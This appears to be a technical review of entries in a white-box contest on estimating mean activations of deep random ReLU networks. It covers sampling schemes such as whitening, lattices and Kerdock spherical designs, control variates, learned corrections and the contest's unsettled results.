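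jamesrahenry reports that on 30 new networks, SSC's squared error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the full fourth-order method. SSC used about half of the Phase 1 budget, while the fourth-order method used roughly a hundred times the full budget. SSC's error also grew more slowly with depth. Doubling the number of layers multiplied it by about 4.6, compared with 6.5 for the third-order method and 17.5 for the fourth-order method. Much of the improvement came from the new part, since switching it off raised the error from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.7 × 10⁻⁶.

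SSC was still 7.9 times less accurate than a method that runs the same networks on a fixed set of evenly spread inputs. Its adjusted score in the contest was 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice plain sampling's 6.2 × 10⁻⁷.

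## Better sampling and carefully chosen input points

The evenly spread inputs that beat SSC by a factor of 7.9 come from a family of methods that run the network on more carefully chosen inputs than plain sampling uses. Most of the best published Phase 1 entries used one of these methods. A sampler's score does not depend on how many runs it makes, so an entrant could improve it only by reducing the compute per run or by getting more accuracy from the same number of runs. A gain of 2 in accuracy means half the squared error.

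### Opposite pairs

The simplest change is to run the network on each random input x and also on its opposite, −x. Any function is the sum of an even part, which has the same value at x and −x, and an odd part, which changes sign. Averaging the two outputs removes the odd part.

Each pair takes two runs, however, so pairing helps only if the odd part makes up more than half of the variance σ². If the even part's share is p, the average over a pair has variance pσ², compared with σ²/2 for the average of two independent runs. Pairing therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 1/(2p).

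amalgonim (2026), in *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong*, found that the even part makes up about 44% of the variance of the final activations, which implies a gain of 1.13. According to jamesrahenry, andrei_bulzan measured 1.14. amalgonim's own direct test gave only 1.007. amalgonim had believed for a month that pairing was worth a factor of 3.65, because the original comparison had not used equal numbers of runs.

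### Whitening

A random sample never has exactly the moments of the distribution it comes from. For example, the coordinates are uncorrelated in the contest's input distribution, but in a sample of a few thousand inputs every pair of coordinates has a small accidental correlation. There are 32,640 pairs at width 256, and their correlations together add noticeable error.

Whitening removes these correlations by adjusting the sample:

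1. Compute the sample's second-moment matrix S, the average of xxᵀ over the inputs.
2. Find a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = S.
3. Replace every input x by L⁻¹x.

The new second-moment matrix is L⁻¹S(L⁻¹)ᵀ, which is exactly the identity matrix, as it should be. A program can save work by applying L⁻¹ to the first weight matrix once, instead of to thousands of inputs. Because L depends on the sample, the adjustment makes the estimate slightly biased, but the bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

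After whitening, the sample gives the exact average of any quadratic function of the input. amalgonim found that quadratic terms make up 18% of the final variance. Pairing and whitening together leave 26% of that variance, so their combined gain is at most 1/(2 × 0.261), or about 1.9. In one of amalgonim's tests, whitening gave a gain of 2.0 ± 0.32. All of the benefit came from removing correlations between coordinates, and correcting only the size of each coordinate did not help.

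### Lattices

Entrants also replaced random inputs with evenly spread ones. A rank-1 lattice of N points uses one whole number g_j for each dimension j. The j-th coordinate of point k is the fractional part of k·g_j/N. With N = 5 and g = (1, 2), the points are (0, 0), (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.8), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6). In a five-by-five grid over the unit square, each row and each column contains exactly one of these points, which would rarely happen with five random points.

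amalgonim's program then shifted all the points by the same random amount, which keeps the estimate unbiased. It folded each coordinate u to 1 − |2u − 1|, so that functions take the same value at both ends of the interval, as lattices work best on such functions. Finally, it converted the coordinates into normally distributed ones. The folding alone was worth a factor of between 1.17 and 1.29.

amalgonim compared several combinations on 24 networks, with 6,178 runs per estimate:

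| Inputs | Gain over independent random inputs |
|---|---|
| Random opposite pairs | 1.01 |
| Lattice | 1.73 |
| Lattice with opposite pairs | 1.46 |
| The same, whitened | 1.72 |
| The same, with exact first-layer averages | 1.76 |

Pairing made the lattice worse because half of the points were now mirror images of the others, and the lattice had already cancelled much of the error that pairing cancels. jamesrahenry reports that omer_kiraz saw the same effect when replacing half of a 20,000-point lattice with mirror images, which raised the error from 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.09 × 10⁻⁶.

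Whitening and the lattice also gave the same benefit. When the inputs were already whitened, switching from random points to a lattice made no measurable difference (a gain factor of 0.97 ± 0.07). amalgonim discovered this only after building a search for better lattices. Four lattices had performed equally well in a careful comparison, but some choices were poor. One of omer_kiraz's sequences had twice the error of another with the same number of points.

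### Separating length from direction

A more useful improvement comes from a property of the contest's networks. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), and multiplication by a weight matrix preserves scaling too. A network f without biases therefore satisfies

f(cx) = c f(x),

so doubling the input doubles the output. This property is called positive homogeneity. Biases would break it because they stay the same size when the input grows.

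Now write the input as x = ru, where r is its length and u is a direction, a point on the sphere of radius 1. For a standard normal input, r and u are independent, because the probability density depends only on the length. It follows that

E[f(x)] = E[r f(u)] = E[r] · E[f(u)].

The average length needs no sampling. The density of r is proportional to rⁿ⁻¹ exp(−r²/2), where the first factor comes from the surface area of a sphere of radius r and the second from the bell curve. This gives

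E[r] = ∫₀^∞ rⁿ exp(−r²/2) dr / ∫₀^∞ rⁿ⁻¹ exp(−r²/2) dr = √2 · Γ((n+1)/2) / Γ(n/2).

Substituting t = r²/2 in both integrals gives expressions in Γ, the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. At n = 256, the average length is 15.984. An entrant can therefore place every input at this distance from the origin and average over directions alone.

Giving all inputs the same length has a small direct benefit because random inputs in 256 dimensions already have nearly equal lengths, with a standard deviation of only 4.4%. The squares of the final averages are about 0.91, so variation in length contributes roughly 0.044² × 0.91, or 0.0018, to a total variance of about 0.0405. Removing it should improve accuracy by 4% to 5%. amalgonim measured improvements of 4.4% in one test and 1.4% in another. The larger benefit is that the problem becomes one of averaging over a sphere, for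 which mathematicians already knew very good sets of points.

### From a circle to 66,048 directions

The average of x⁴ over the unit circle, where x is the horizontal coordinate, is 3/8. At the four points where the axes cross the circle, x⁴ equals 1, 0, 1 and 0, which averages to 1/2. If those points are rotated by 45 degrees, x⁴ equals 1/4 at each of them. Averaging over all eight points gives exactly 3/8.

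Each square consists of two perpendicular directions, which form a basis, and their opposites. Every direction in one basis makes the same angle, apart from sign, with both directions in the other. Mathematicians call such bases mutually unbiased.

In 256 dimensions, a basis here means 256 directions at right angles to one another. Two bases are mutually unbiased if the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other always has the same absolute value. Each cosine must then be 1/16 or −1/16, an angle of about 86 or 94 degrees, because the squares of a direction's cosines with the members of a basis add up to 1. At most 129 bases can all be mutually unbiased with one another. With opposites included, 129 bases contain 2 × 129 × 256 = 66,048 directions.

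One basis is the coordinate axes. In the other 128, every coordinate of every direction is 1/16 or −1/16, and the signs come from a Kerdock code, a set of binary patterns from error-correction theory. Several teams, including skye_nygaard, kaileh57, Team Puffi and skibidi toilet, used all 129 bases.

The 66,048 directions form a spherical 5-design, so the average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less over these directions exactly equals its average over the whole sphere. Terms of odd degree cancel because each direction is paired with its opposite. Each basis alone gives the correct average for terms of degree 2, but degree 4 requires combining the bases, as on the circle.

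For example, take one direction v from the set and average the fourth power of the cosine between v and every member, including v itself, counting each opposite pair once. The direction v contributes 1, the rest of its basis contributes 0, and the 32,768 directions in other bases contribute 1/65,536 each, or one half in total. The average is 1.5/33,024 = 1/22,016. The average over the whole sphere is the same, 3/(n(n+2)) = 3/(256 × 258) = 1/22,016.

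In 256 dimensions, a 5-design made of opposite pairs needs at least 32,896 pairs, and this one has 33,024, or 66,048 points. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024) proved in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* that no arrangement of 66,048 points on this sphere has its two closest points farther apart.

Entrants lost accuracy when they used only some of the bases. skibidi toilet got 1.44 times the full set's error with 97 of them, although the smaller number of points alone should have raised it only 1.33 times. skye_nygaard (2026) similarly found in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* that error grew faster than computation fell, so every reduced set scored worse.

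Opposites also matter much more here than in random sampling. ely2sh found that leaving them out made the product of error and computation 119 times larger.

### A cheap first layer

Running a network on all 66,048 directions in the ordinary way would take 2.77 × 10¹¹ operations, slightly more than the Phase 1 budget. The structure of the Kerdock set removes nearly all of the work in the first layer, which brings the total under the budget.

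The directions in each of the 128 bases come from a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, a particular arrangement of 1s and −1s, with some of the signs flipped. Multiplying by this matrix takes only additions and subtractions. A program flips the signs of some rows of the weight matrix, then transforms each column of 256 values in eight rounds. Each round pairs the values differently and replaces each pair a and b with a + b and a − b, using 256 additions or subtractions in total. Per basis, this takes 8 × 256² operations instead of about 2 × 256³, or about 64 times fewer. The coordinate axes need almost no arithmetic, because their first-layer inputs are the weights multiplied by 15.984.

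Part of the second layer also takes little compute. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, skibidi toilet calculated the second-layer inputs for half of the directions, then subtracted a linear term, computed with another fast transform, to get the inputs for the opposite directions. This shortcut doesn't work from the third layer on.

skye_nygaard's program used 98.9% of the budget with the fast first layer and ordinary multiplication in the later layers. Strassen's algorithm then reduced this to 64.3% with essentially no change in the error, which improved the score by a factor of 1.54. The earlier switch to the Kerdock set had improved the score by as much.

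### How much the choice of points matters

skibidi toilet measured the variance per run on 30 networks. It was 0.0420 for independent random inputs, 0.0290 for random opposite pairs of fixed length, and 0.0185 for the full Kerdock set. The choice of inputs therefore gave a total gain of 2.3, or the accuracy of about 150,000 random runs from 66,048.

Two other groups compared different sets of points with similar numbers of runs. The table gives each set's squared error relative to that of 128 Kerdock bases. The first column is from Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, and the second is from ely2sh (2026), in *The missing basis was not the mechanism*.

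| Set of inputs | Team Puffi | ely2sh |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random inputs | 2.36 | – |
| Sobol points (a standard evenly spread sequence) with opposites | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| Corners of a randomly turned simplex | 1.35 | – |
| Randomly turned bases | – | 1.29 |
| Walsh–Hadamard bases with random signs | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| 128 Kerdock bases | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 129 bases | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The results agree well for Sobol points but differ on how much the last basis, the coordinate axes, reduces the error. Team Puffi found that adding it reduced the error by 19%, while ely2sh found a reduction of 0.9%.

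ely2sh's figure has much better support. It comes from 200 networks that ely2sh had not used during development, with 16 orientations of the points, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.3% to 1.5%. Team Puffi used 50 networks that it had already examined, and called its comparison exploratory. The extra basis also supplies less than 1% of the points. If Team Puffi added it to the same 128 bases in the same orientation, an improvement of 19% is hard to explain. If the orientations differed, chance could account for much of it, since skibidi toilet puts the standard error of a 50-network average at about 10%.

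ely2sh had at first made a mistake about this basis. The entry used only 128 bases, and ely2sh had believed that they formed a 5-design. A check showed that one was missing, and adding it hardly improved the estimates. Exactness at degree 4 could not be what made the set so good, so ely2sh looked for another explanation and found a theorem.

### Two proofs that the Kerdock set is hard to beat

ely2sh's theorem covers sets of directions made of two or more bases and their opposites, all with equal weight. For infinitely wide random ReLU networks of any depth, it states that the expected squared error is smallest exactly when all the bases are mutually unbiased, provided that enough such bases exist.

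The proof starts from two inputs on the unit sphere whose directions have cosine ρ. Multiply the network's outputs for the two inputs and average over random weights. With one layer, the result is

T(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ] / π,

scaled so that T(1) = 1. This is the angle formula for pairs of first-layer neurons in another form. With L layers, the result is T applied L times.

For a set of N directions and their opposites, the expected squared error is then

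(1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j J(u_i·u_j) − q.

J(ρ) is the average of the L-layer result at ρ and at −ρ, and q is the same for every set of points. The error therefore depends only on the angles between directions. Directions within a basis are all at right angles to each other, so only the angles between directions in different bases can change the error.

For any two bases in 256 dimensions, the squared cosines ρ² between their vectors average exactly 1/256. ely2sh showed that J is a strictly convex function of ρ², meaning its graph curves upward. Because the average of ρ² is fixed, the average of J is lowest when every ρ² equals 1/256, which is the definition of mutually unbiased bases.

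The theorem also predicted a value of 0.93% for the missing basis, almost exactly what ely2sh measured. It predicted 19% more error for randomly turned bases than for Kerdock bases, but the measured difference was 29%, so networks of width 256 do not behave entirely like infinitely wide ones.

kaileh57 proved a broader result for networks with 32 layers, again infinitely wide. According to jamesrahenry, it covers every fixed set of at most 66,048 directions, whether or not they form bases, and any weights that are not negative. No such set can have an expected error more than 0.0233% below that of the full Kerdock set. The proof replaces the function for pairs of inputs with a polynomial of degree 5 that is never larger, which gives a lower limit on the error of any permitted set. A computer checked the calculation with arithmetic that keeps track of rounding errors.

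The two theorems concern the average error over all random networks and do not cover a program that chooses its directions or weights after reading the network. The best fixed choice for the average can be far from the best one for a particular network. Team Puffi used the true answers to show that a few dozen bases could beat the full set on a given network, but it had no reliable way to pick them in advance.

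Neither theorem covers negative weights either. In kaileh57's kind of proof, each pair of directions counts in proportion to the product of their weights. If one weight is negative, the product can be negative, which reverses the inequality between the function and the polynomial. kaileh57 tried adding two extra lines of directions and letting an optimiser choose the weights, and none of the weights came out negative. The search was small, though, and nobody has proved a limit for signed weights.

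### Why higher-degree exactness brings little

ReLU has a kink at zero, and polynomials approximate kinks poorly, which limits the benefit of moving to a set of points that is exact for polynomials of degree 6 and beyond. On the interval from −1 to 1, the error of the best polynomial approximation to |x|, which also has a kink at zero, shrinks only in proportion to 1 divided by the degree. For a smooth function such as exp(x), the error shrinks faster than exponentially.

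trim_qewas found that terms of degree 7 or higher account for 10% to 16% of the variance, and that contributions fall off slowly as the degree increases. From this, trim_qewas estimated that exactness at higher degrees could improve on plain sampling by a factor of 7 to 9 at most. Replacing ReLU with a smooth version reduced the high-degree contributions by a factor of 3 to 7, which supports the idea that they are caused by the thousands of kinks in a deep network.

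Placing points to avoid the kinks does not work either. jamesrahenry reports that trim_qewas measured the distance from a random input to the nearest place where some neuron switches on or off. The median distance was 0.00011, while the inputs have a length of about 16.

The number of points needed is an even tighter limit. skibidi toilet calculates that exactness at degree 6 would take at least 2,861,952 directions, 43 times as many as the Kerdock set. In kaileh57's analysis, degree 6 accounts for only 14% of the error that the Kerdock set leaves, so removing it would barely improve accuracy per run.

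No set with the same number of points can do much better than the Kerdock set at degree 6. The relevant measure is the sum of the sixth powers of the cosines between all pairs of directions, including each direction paired with itself and with its opposite. Those two cosines are 1 and −1, so each direction adds at least 2 to the sum, and the total for 66,048 directions is at least 132,096. The Kerdock set's total is 132,354, only 0.2% above this lower bound.

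However, counting adjustable coordinates can overestimate how many points are needed. amalgonim argued that exactness at degree 4 would need about 718,000 points, because smaller sets have fewer adjustable coordinates than there are conditions to satisfy. The Kerdock set meets all of the conditions with less than a tenth as many points, because its symmetry makes many of them hold automatically, which amalgonim's argument did not take into account. skibidi toilet's figure for degree 6 does not have this weakness, because it comes from a proven lower bound.

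### Whether these methods are white-box

The rules allowed all of these methods, but they are mostly not white-box, because the programs use the weights mainly to run the network. The Kerdock directions, for example, are the same for every network, and skye_nygaard writes that the set "never looks at the weights".

These sampling methods make some use of the network's structure. Fixing the length of the inputs requires knowing that the network has no biases, and many entrants replaced the sampled first-layer averages with exact ones calculated from the weights. ely2sh measured a benefit of 0.8% to 3% from that replacement, so nearly all of the accuracy came from running the network on well-chosen inputs.

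The methods also don't meet ARC's standard for a mechanistic estimate, because they assume that untested inputs behave like the tested ones. A 5-design guarantees the correct average only for the part of the network's output that is a polynomial of degree 5 or less. The assumption works very well for random networks, but 66,048 evenly spread directions could miss a rare trigger just as a random sample could.

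Team Puffi submitted SSC as its "mechanistic approach" and a separate program, based on the Kerdock set, to compete on score. The second program's score was 18 times better.

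## Methods that combine sampling with analysis of the weights

The higher-scoring of Team Puffi's two programs ran the network on the Kerdock set and corrected the sampled result using the average activations in the first nine layers, which it calculated from the weights. Several other leading entries also combined sampling with analysis of the weights. An analytic estimate that is far too inaccurate to submit by itself can still indicate where a sampler should use its computation, or how unrepresentative its sample was.

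### Sorting neurons into off, on and uncertain

Since most neurons deep in these networks hardly ever switch on or off, applying a ReLU to each of them thousands of times is mostly wasted work. Team SOX (the entrants natasha_stewart and yangxinyu_xie) built an estimator around this fact and described it in *Phase I Submission*. pranay212 reused the idea with different input points and gave the exact thresholds in *BCH Orthogonal-Array Cubature for Deep Random ReLU MLPs*. The program works as follows:

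1. Estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every neuron's input from the weights, ignoring correlations.
2. Label a neuron "dead" if μ/σ is below −3, "on" if it is above 3, and "kink" otherwise.
3. Run the network on 512 pilot inputs. If a neuron's behaviour there does not support its label, change the label to "kink".
4. Remove the dead neurons and run the smaller network on the rest of the inputs.
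5. In the last two layers, treat the on neurons as linear and apply the ReLU only to the kink neurons.

If a neuron's input is normal with μ/σ = −3, it is positive for about one input in 740, and the average after the ReLU is only 0.0004σ. Skipping the ReLU on a neuron with μ/σ = 3 causes an error of the same size. Skipping the ReLU saves work because two consecutive linear steps combine into a single matrix, which the program computes once instead of applying both steps to every input.

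Both teams also avoided multiplying by zeros. They ordered the neurons by how often they fire, so that the zeros in each run gathered at one end, and used smaller matrices for runs with many zeros.

Team SOX reached a raw error of 2.18 × 10⁻⁷ and an adjusted score of 1.551 × 10⁻⁷. pranay212's first version with sorted neurons scored 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and the final version scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷. Much of that improvement came from shortcuts in the arithmetic and from new input points, which were a balanced set of sign patterns from a BCH error-correcting code. The final version's raw error of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ was the lowest that jamesrahenry found in any Phase 1 write-up.

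Sorting reduces the compute each run needs but barely improves accuracy. Team SOX found that the on neurons account for 74.4% of the squared error in the final layer, and that all of this error comes from sampling. Treating these neurons as linear does not reduce the error, because applying a linear function to the average of its inputs gives the same result as averaging its outputs. Team SOX also warned that the method does not transfer easily to other architectures.

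Removing too many neurons is dangerous, as ely2sh found with a pilot of 1,024 runs. Dropping neurons that fired at most once reduced the computation by about 8% and changed the raw error by only 0.07%. ely2sh then raised the threshold on ten networks:

| Drop neurons that fired at most | Average neurons kept per layer | Raw error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 214.7 | 2.2 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 times | 204.6 | 2.2 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
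| 16 times | 199.3 | 4.67 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 times | 192.4 | 1.89 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64 times | 184.3 | 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ |

When the threshold rose from 8 to 64, the program dropped only 20 more neurons per layer, but the error grew more than fiftyfold. A neuron that fires for 5% of inputs has an average activation of about 0.02σ if its own input is normally distributed, which is about 55 times the average for a neuron at the cutoff of −3. Dropping the neuron removes this contribution from every run, so extra runs do not reduce the error, which carries into later layers.

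Other entrants took precautions against this. Team Puffi replaced each dropped neuron with its average over 1,536 pilot runs. In *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score*, konstantin_baltsat dropped a neuron only when the analytic estimate and the pilot agreed, then added its estimated mean back into the next layer.

### Control variates

A different technique, the control variate, reduces the sampling error itself. Lam and Wang's *Control Variates Beyond Mean* describes it as a way to bring the known mean of a related variable into a simulation.

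Suppose a middle-layer neuron averages 0.52 over the sampled inputs, but its true average is 0.50. If a final-layer activation tends to rise by 0.3 for every increase of 1 in the middle-layer activation, the sampled average of the final-layer activation is probably about 0.006 too high, and the program can subtract that amount.

In general, let X be the final activation and Y the control, whose mean m is known. With averages X̄ and Ȳ over N independent runs, the corrected estimate is

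X̄ − β(Ȳ − m).

For any fixed β this has the same expected value as X̄, because Ȳ − m averages to zero. Its variance is

[Var(X) − 2β Cov(X, Y) + β² Var(Y)] / N.

This is a quadratic in β, with its minimum at β = Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y). Substituting that value gives

Var(X) (1 − ρ²) / N,

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

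The contest's networks offer a natural set of controls, because every run already computes the activations of all the earlier layers. hyojun_kwon, in *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, used a whole layer of activations as the control and fitted the coefficients by ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large coefficients. The choice of layer mattered a great deal:

- First-layer activations have exactly known means, but they reduced the variance only by a factor of about 1.2, equivalent to a correlation of 0.41. Too much happens between the first layer and the last.
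- Activations in the next-to-last layer, with their true means supplied, reduced it by a factor of about 110, equivalent to a correlation of 0.995. No entrant had those true means.
- A control in the middle of the network, with means from an analytic estimate, gave a factor of 2.39. hyojun_kwon measured this by fitting the coefficients on half of the runs and correcting the other half.

hyojun_kwon's entry placed its control at layer 6 and scored 2.90 × 10⁻⁷, a little under half the score of plain sampling.

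The limit is the accuracy of m. If the analytic mean is wrong by δ, the correction shifts the estimate by βδ in every sample. The squared error gains a term β²δ², which does not shrink as N grows. Minimising the total again gives a smaller coefficient:

β = Cov(X, Y) / (Var(Y) + Nδ²).

A program with an inaccurate mean should therefore use its control cautiously, and more cautiously still when it has many samples.

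In *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, the entrant mliston tried controls at three depths on 30 networks to separate the benefit of a later control from the harm of a less accurate mean. Each control used either the mean from cumulant propagation or a nearly exact one, which a real entry could not have obtained. The raw error without a control was 1.928 × 10⁻⁶.

| Control layer | Error with the analytic mean | Error with a nearly exact mean |
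|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.785 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.565 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 18 | 1.845 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.359 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 24 | 1.896 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.056 × 10⁻⁶ |

The control at layer 24 removed 45.2% of the error with nearly exact means, but less than 2% with analytic means. Later activations contain more information about the output, but by then cumulant propagation has accumulated too much error for a program to use that information.

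hyojun_kwon estimated that removing 20% of the remaining error in the analytic means at layer 12 would make a control there better than the best one available, which is at layer 8. Removing half of that error would bring the score to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷.

Team Puffi put its control at layer 9. Its analytic estimate for the early layers used 90 coefficients fitted on other networks, and at layer 9 it had about half the squared error of ARC's third-order method. The program then used 18,432 of its runs to fit a linear map from the layer-9 activations to the final ones. It applied this map to the difference between the sampled and analytic layer-9 means and subtracted 75% of the result from the final estimate.

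This correction reduced the raw error on 50 networks by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%), from 3.112 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.564 × 10⁻⁷. It helped on 34 of the 50. Team Puffi had already used these networks during development, so the gain on new ones could be somewhat smaller.

Team Puffi's gain of 17.6% is much smaller than hyojun_kwon's factor of 2.39, probably because Team Puffi started from better input points. Good input points already remove much of the error that control variates would remove. According to jamesrahenry, qi_zhang5 found that a linear control improved results by a factor of 1.42 with random inputs but only 1.04 with Sobol points.

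For the Kerdock set, kaileh57 proved an extreme case of this overlap. The set exactly averages polynomials in the input of degree 5 or less. If the control is such a polynomial and all inputs have the same length, Ȳ always equals m, so the program has nothing to subtract. Activations inside the network are not polynomials in the input, so they can still help as controls.

### Weighted averages of two estimates

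A program can also make one estimate by analysis and another by sampling, then average them. If the analytic estimate gets a weight of w, the squared error of the combination is

w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C.

A is the squared error of the analytic estimate, B is that of the sampled one, and C is the average product of their errors. When the errors are unrelated, C is zero. A positive C means that the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, which makes averaging less useful. The best weight is

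w = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C).

One Phase 2 entrant, in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave 75% of the weight to covariance propagation and 25% to sampling with whitened opposite pairs. On 100 public networks, covariance propagation alone had a raw error of 4.05 × 10⁻⁶. The sampled estimate used 4,038 runs and was much worse, at 10.74 × 10⁻⁶. The correlation between the errors was only 0.038, which makes C about 0.25 × 10⁻⁶. In units of 10⁻⁶, the error of the combination is

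0.5625 × 4.05 + 0.0625 × 10.74 + 0.375 × 0.25 ≈ 2.28 + 0.67 + 0.09 = 3.04.

The sampled estimate had more than two and a half times the error of the analytic one, yet including it improved the result by 24.85%. Its large error adds little to the combined estimate's error because the formula squares the sampled estimate's weight of 25%.

The extra runs did not raise the multiplier, because the entry used only 9.35% of the budget in total, which is below the multiplier floor. The adjusted score therefore fell by the same proportion as the raw error, from 4.05 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.04 × 10⁻⁷. The entry scored 3.00 × 10⁻⁷ on the official grader.

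The entrant chose the weights before testing them on the full set. The best weight for covariance propagation was 73.4%, which would have improved the score by only about 0.1%. Using the true answers to choose the best weight for each network would have gained another 1.7%. The measured improvement depended more on the number of networks tested, and had appeared to be 32% on the first eight.

The best weights were very different in Phase 1, because its deeper networks made analytic estimates less accurate. Uncorrected covariance propagation had an error of about 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, while plain sampling with a tenth of the budget had an error of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the errors are unrelated, the analytic estimate should get only about 7% of the weight. andrei_bulzan started from the more accurate Kerdock set and moved the mean inputs to the final layer 1.9% of the way toward an analytic estimate.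 Together with a small rescaling of the output, this reduced the raw error by 1.4%.

Calculating the entire last layer analytically did not work well. In *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026), radiant-allomancer sampled the first 31 layers and calculated the final averages with a formula that corrected for skewness and heavy tails. The entry scored 4.98 × 10⁻⁷ after regrading, behind entries that only averaged well-chosen samples. When jamesrahenry made a similar substitution in another sampler, the error became 1.35 times larger. The formula takes its inputs from the sampled runs, so it keeps most of their sampling error and adds approximation error.

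### Corrections learned from other networks

Many entrants measured an estimator's errors on one set of random networks and trained a correction to apply to new ones. The results varied widely.

The corrections that worked accounted for what happens in later layers. hyojun_kwon fitted a ridge regression for each layer and passed each corrected mean into the next layer. The regressions used 13 quantities that the estimator already computes, such as μ/σ and the predicted mean. On new 32-layer networks, this removed 71% of the analytic estimate's error.

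jamesrahenry, whose real name is James Henry, achieved the eightfold improvement over uncorrected propagation with a similar design. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, calls it a "trajectory-calibrated moment chain".

Corrections trained on one isolated part of an estimator usually failed on new networks. jamesrahenry reports that konstantin_baltsat's local models made the error 3.5 times larger in validation, and that skye_nygaard's did not improve the complete score. Another entrant, evaaaz, improved an analytic estimate by a factor of 2.3, but beating sampling required a factor of about 17.

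A local model is trained on inputs that the uncorrected estimator produces. Applying the correction changes the inputs to later layers, so errors that previously cancelled no longer cancel as well.

A more flexible model does not solve the problem if its inputs lack the necessary information. When hyojun_kwon expanded the regression from 13 quantities to 31, all of the new quantities came from the same inaccurate moments, and the error fell by only another 2.7%.

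Tailoring a correction to each network faces another obstacle. jamesrahenry reports an argument from trim_qewas that the ideal adjustment depends on the random error itself, while the quantities available inside the estimator depend on the error's square. Errors of +0.001 and −0.001 have the same square, so the program may be able to determine the size of its error but not which way to correct it.

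Liston used a learned model for a narrower purpose, to improve the analytic mean used by a control variate at layer 22. The model was a small recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters, which processes the layers in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. On 20 networks with 30,000 runs each, it lowered the raw error by 17.2%. The best strength tested for the control rose from 0.10 to 0.55, as expected with a smaller δ. With 60,000 runs, the best setting was to turn the control off unless the program used the learned correction, which then lowered the error by 19.1%.

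The model's corrections picked up some of the sampling noise, which made the control variate less effective. A control variate compares the sampled mean with an independent estimate of the true mean. If the sampled mean were an input to the model, the model's output might simply match it, and the comparison would show no difference. Liston had partly foreseen this and withheld the gap between the sampled and analytic means, but five of the model's other inputs still came from the same runs. The random part of the corrections had a correlation of 0.885 with the sampling noise at layer 22. As a result, the control explained only 42.5% of the noise in the output, down from 66.9% before the correction. Averaging the corrections over several independent samples would have reduced the error by another 22.6%, but the entry could not do this within its budget.

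*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) gives a full description of keenanpepper's learned network, which uses no sampling. The network carries means, second moments and a compressed set of third cumulants through all 32 layers, along with extra numbers for each neuron. Training determines what these extra numbers represent. keenanpepper trained the updates for all the layers together, so that each learned to work with the outputs of the others. The raw error was 1.50 × 10⁻⁵, several times lower than that of uncorrected covariance propagation but far higher than that of sampling with the full budget.

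The design centred on an attention component, which lets a neuron's update depend on a learned weighting of the other neurons. After roughly ninety experiments with it, keenanpepper deleted the component from the finished program, and the predictions changed only in the fifth significant digit. The component had used 61% of the computation. Without it, the program would have fallen below the multiplier floor and scored 1.50 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.95 × 10⁻⁶.

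keenanpepper's other tests show how hard it is to judge one part of such a system separately. In the forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper reported that swapping a new part into an already trained program had given a misleading result six times out of six. The other parts had adapted to the old one. Only retraining the entire chain showed whether a change was useful.

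### The ideal weights for each network

Another way to use information about a particular network is to weight the bases of the Kerdock set unequally. Each of the 129 bases gives a complete estimate of the final averages, and the usual method weights these estimates equally. Some bases give more accurate estimates for a given network than others, so unequal weights could reduce the error.

Team Puffi tried a simple version of this, using 38 of the 128 Kerdock bases. Taking the first 38 for every network gave a raw error of 1.00 × 10⁻⁶. When the team used the true answers to select 38 bases for each network, the error fell to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. The team then tried to select bases without the true answers, by adding whichever basis brought the sampled averages in an early layer closest to a reference value. This improved the match in the early layer but did not reliably reduce the final error, because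 later layers changed the remaining error and created more.

andrei_bulzan allowed any combination of weights on all 129 bases. According to jamesrahenry, the ideal weights for each network removed 95.64% of the error. With 129 weights and only 256 outputs to fit, some of that gain comes from fitting accidents. andrei_bulzan therefore also fitted the weights on some outputs and tested them on others. The error was still about 5.5 times smaller than with equal weights, so the outputs share much of their error and one set of weights can correct many of them at once.

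Finding those weights requires the true answers. andrei_bulzan looked for a substitute among the analytic quantities that an entry could compute, but the best adjustment based on them was almost unrelated to the ideal one (cosine 0.018) and removed only 1.1% of the error. jamesrahenry suspected that the leading Phase 1 entry relied on a workable substitute, because it had about 5.2 times less raw error than typical Kerdock entries.

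## Results of the rounds

Neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have announced the winners of either prize round by early December 2026. The participant who gave 15 November as the date did so when asking AIcrowd about payment, and AIcrowd's reply neither confirmed nor corrected it. ARC's blog listed no results on 12 November, and the note Hilton and colleagues posted there on 4 December does not mention the contest. In June, AIcrowd promised a report with the final leaderboard, comparisons with standard methods and a classification of the entries.

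The public leaderboards are the best evidence of the results for now, but they do not decide the prizes. Their scores can separate entries that differ by a factor of two, but not always entries that differ by 10%. An entry by skye_nygaard (2026) averaged 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ on the 50 public networks, with a best result of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and a worst of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷.

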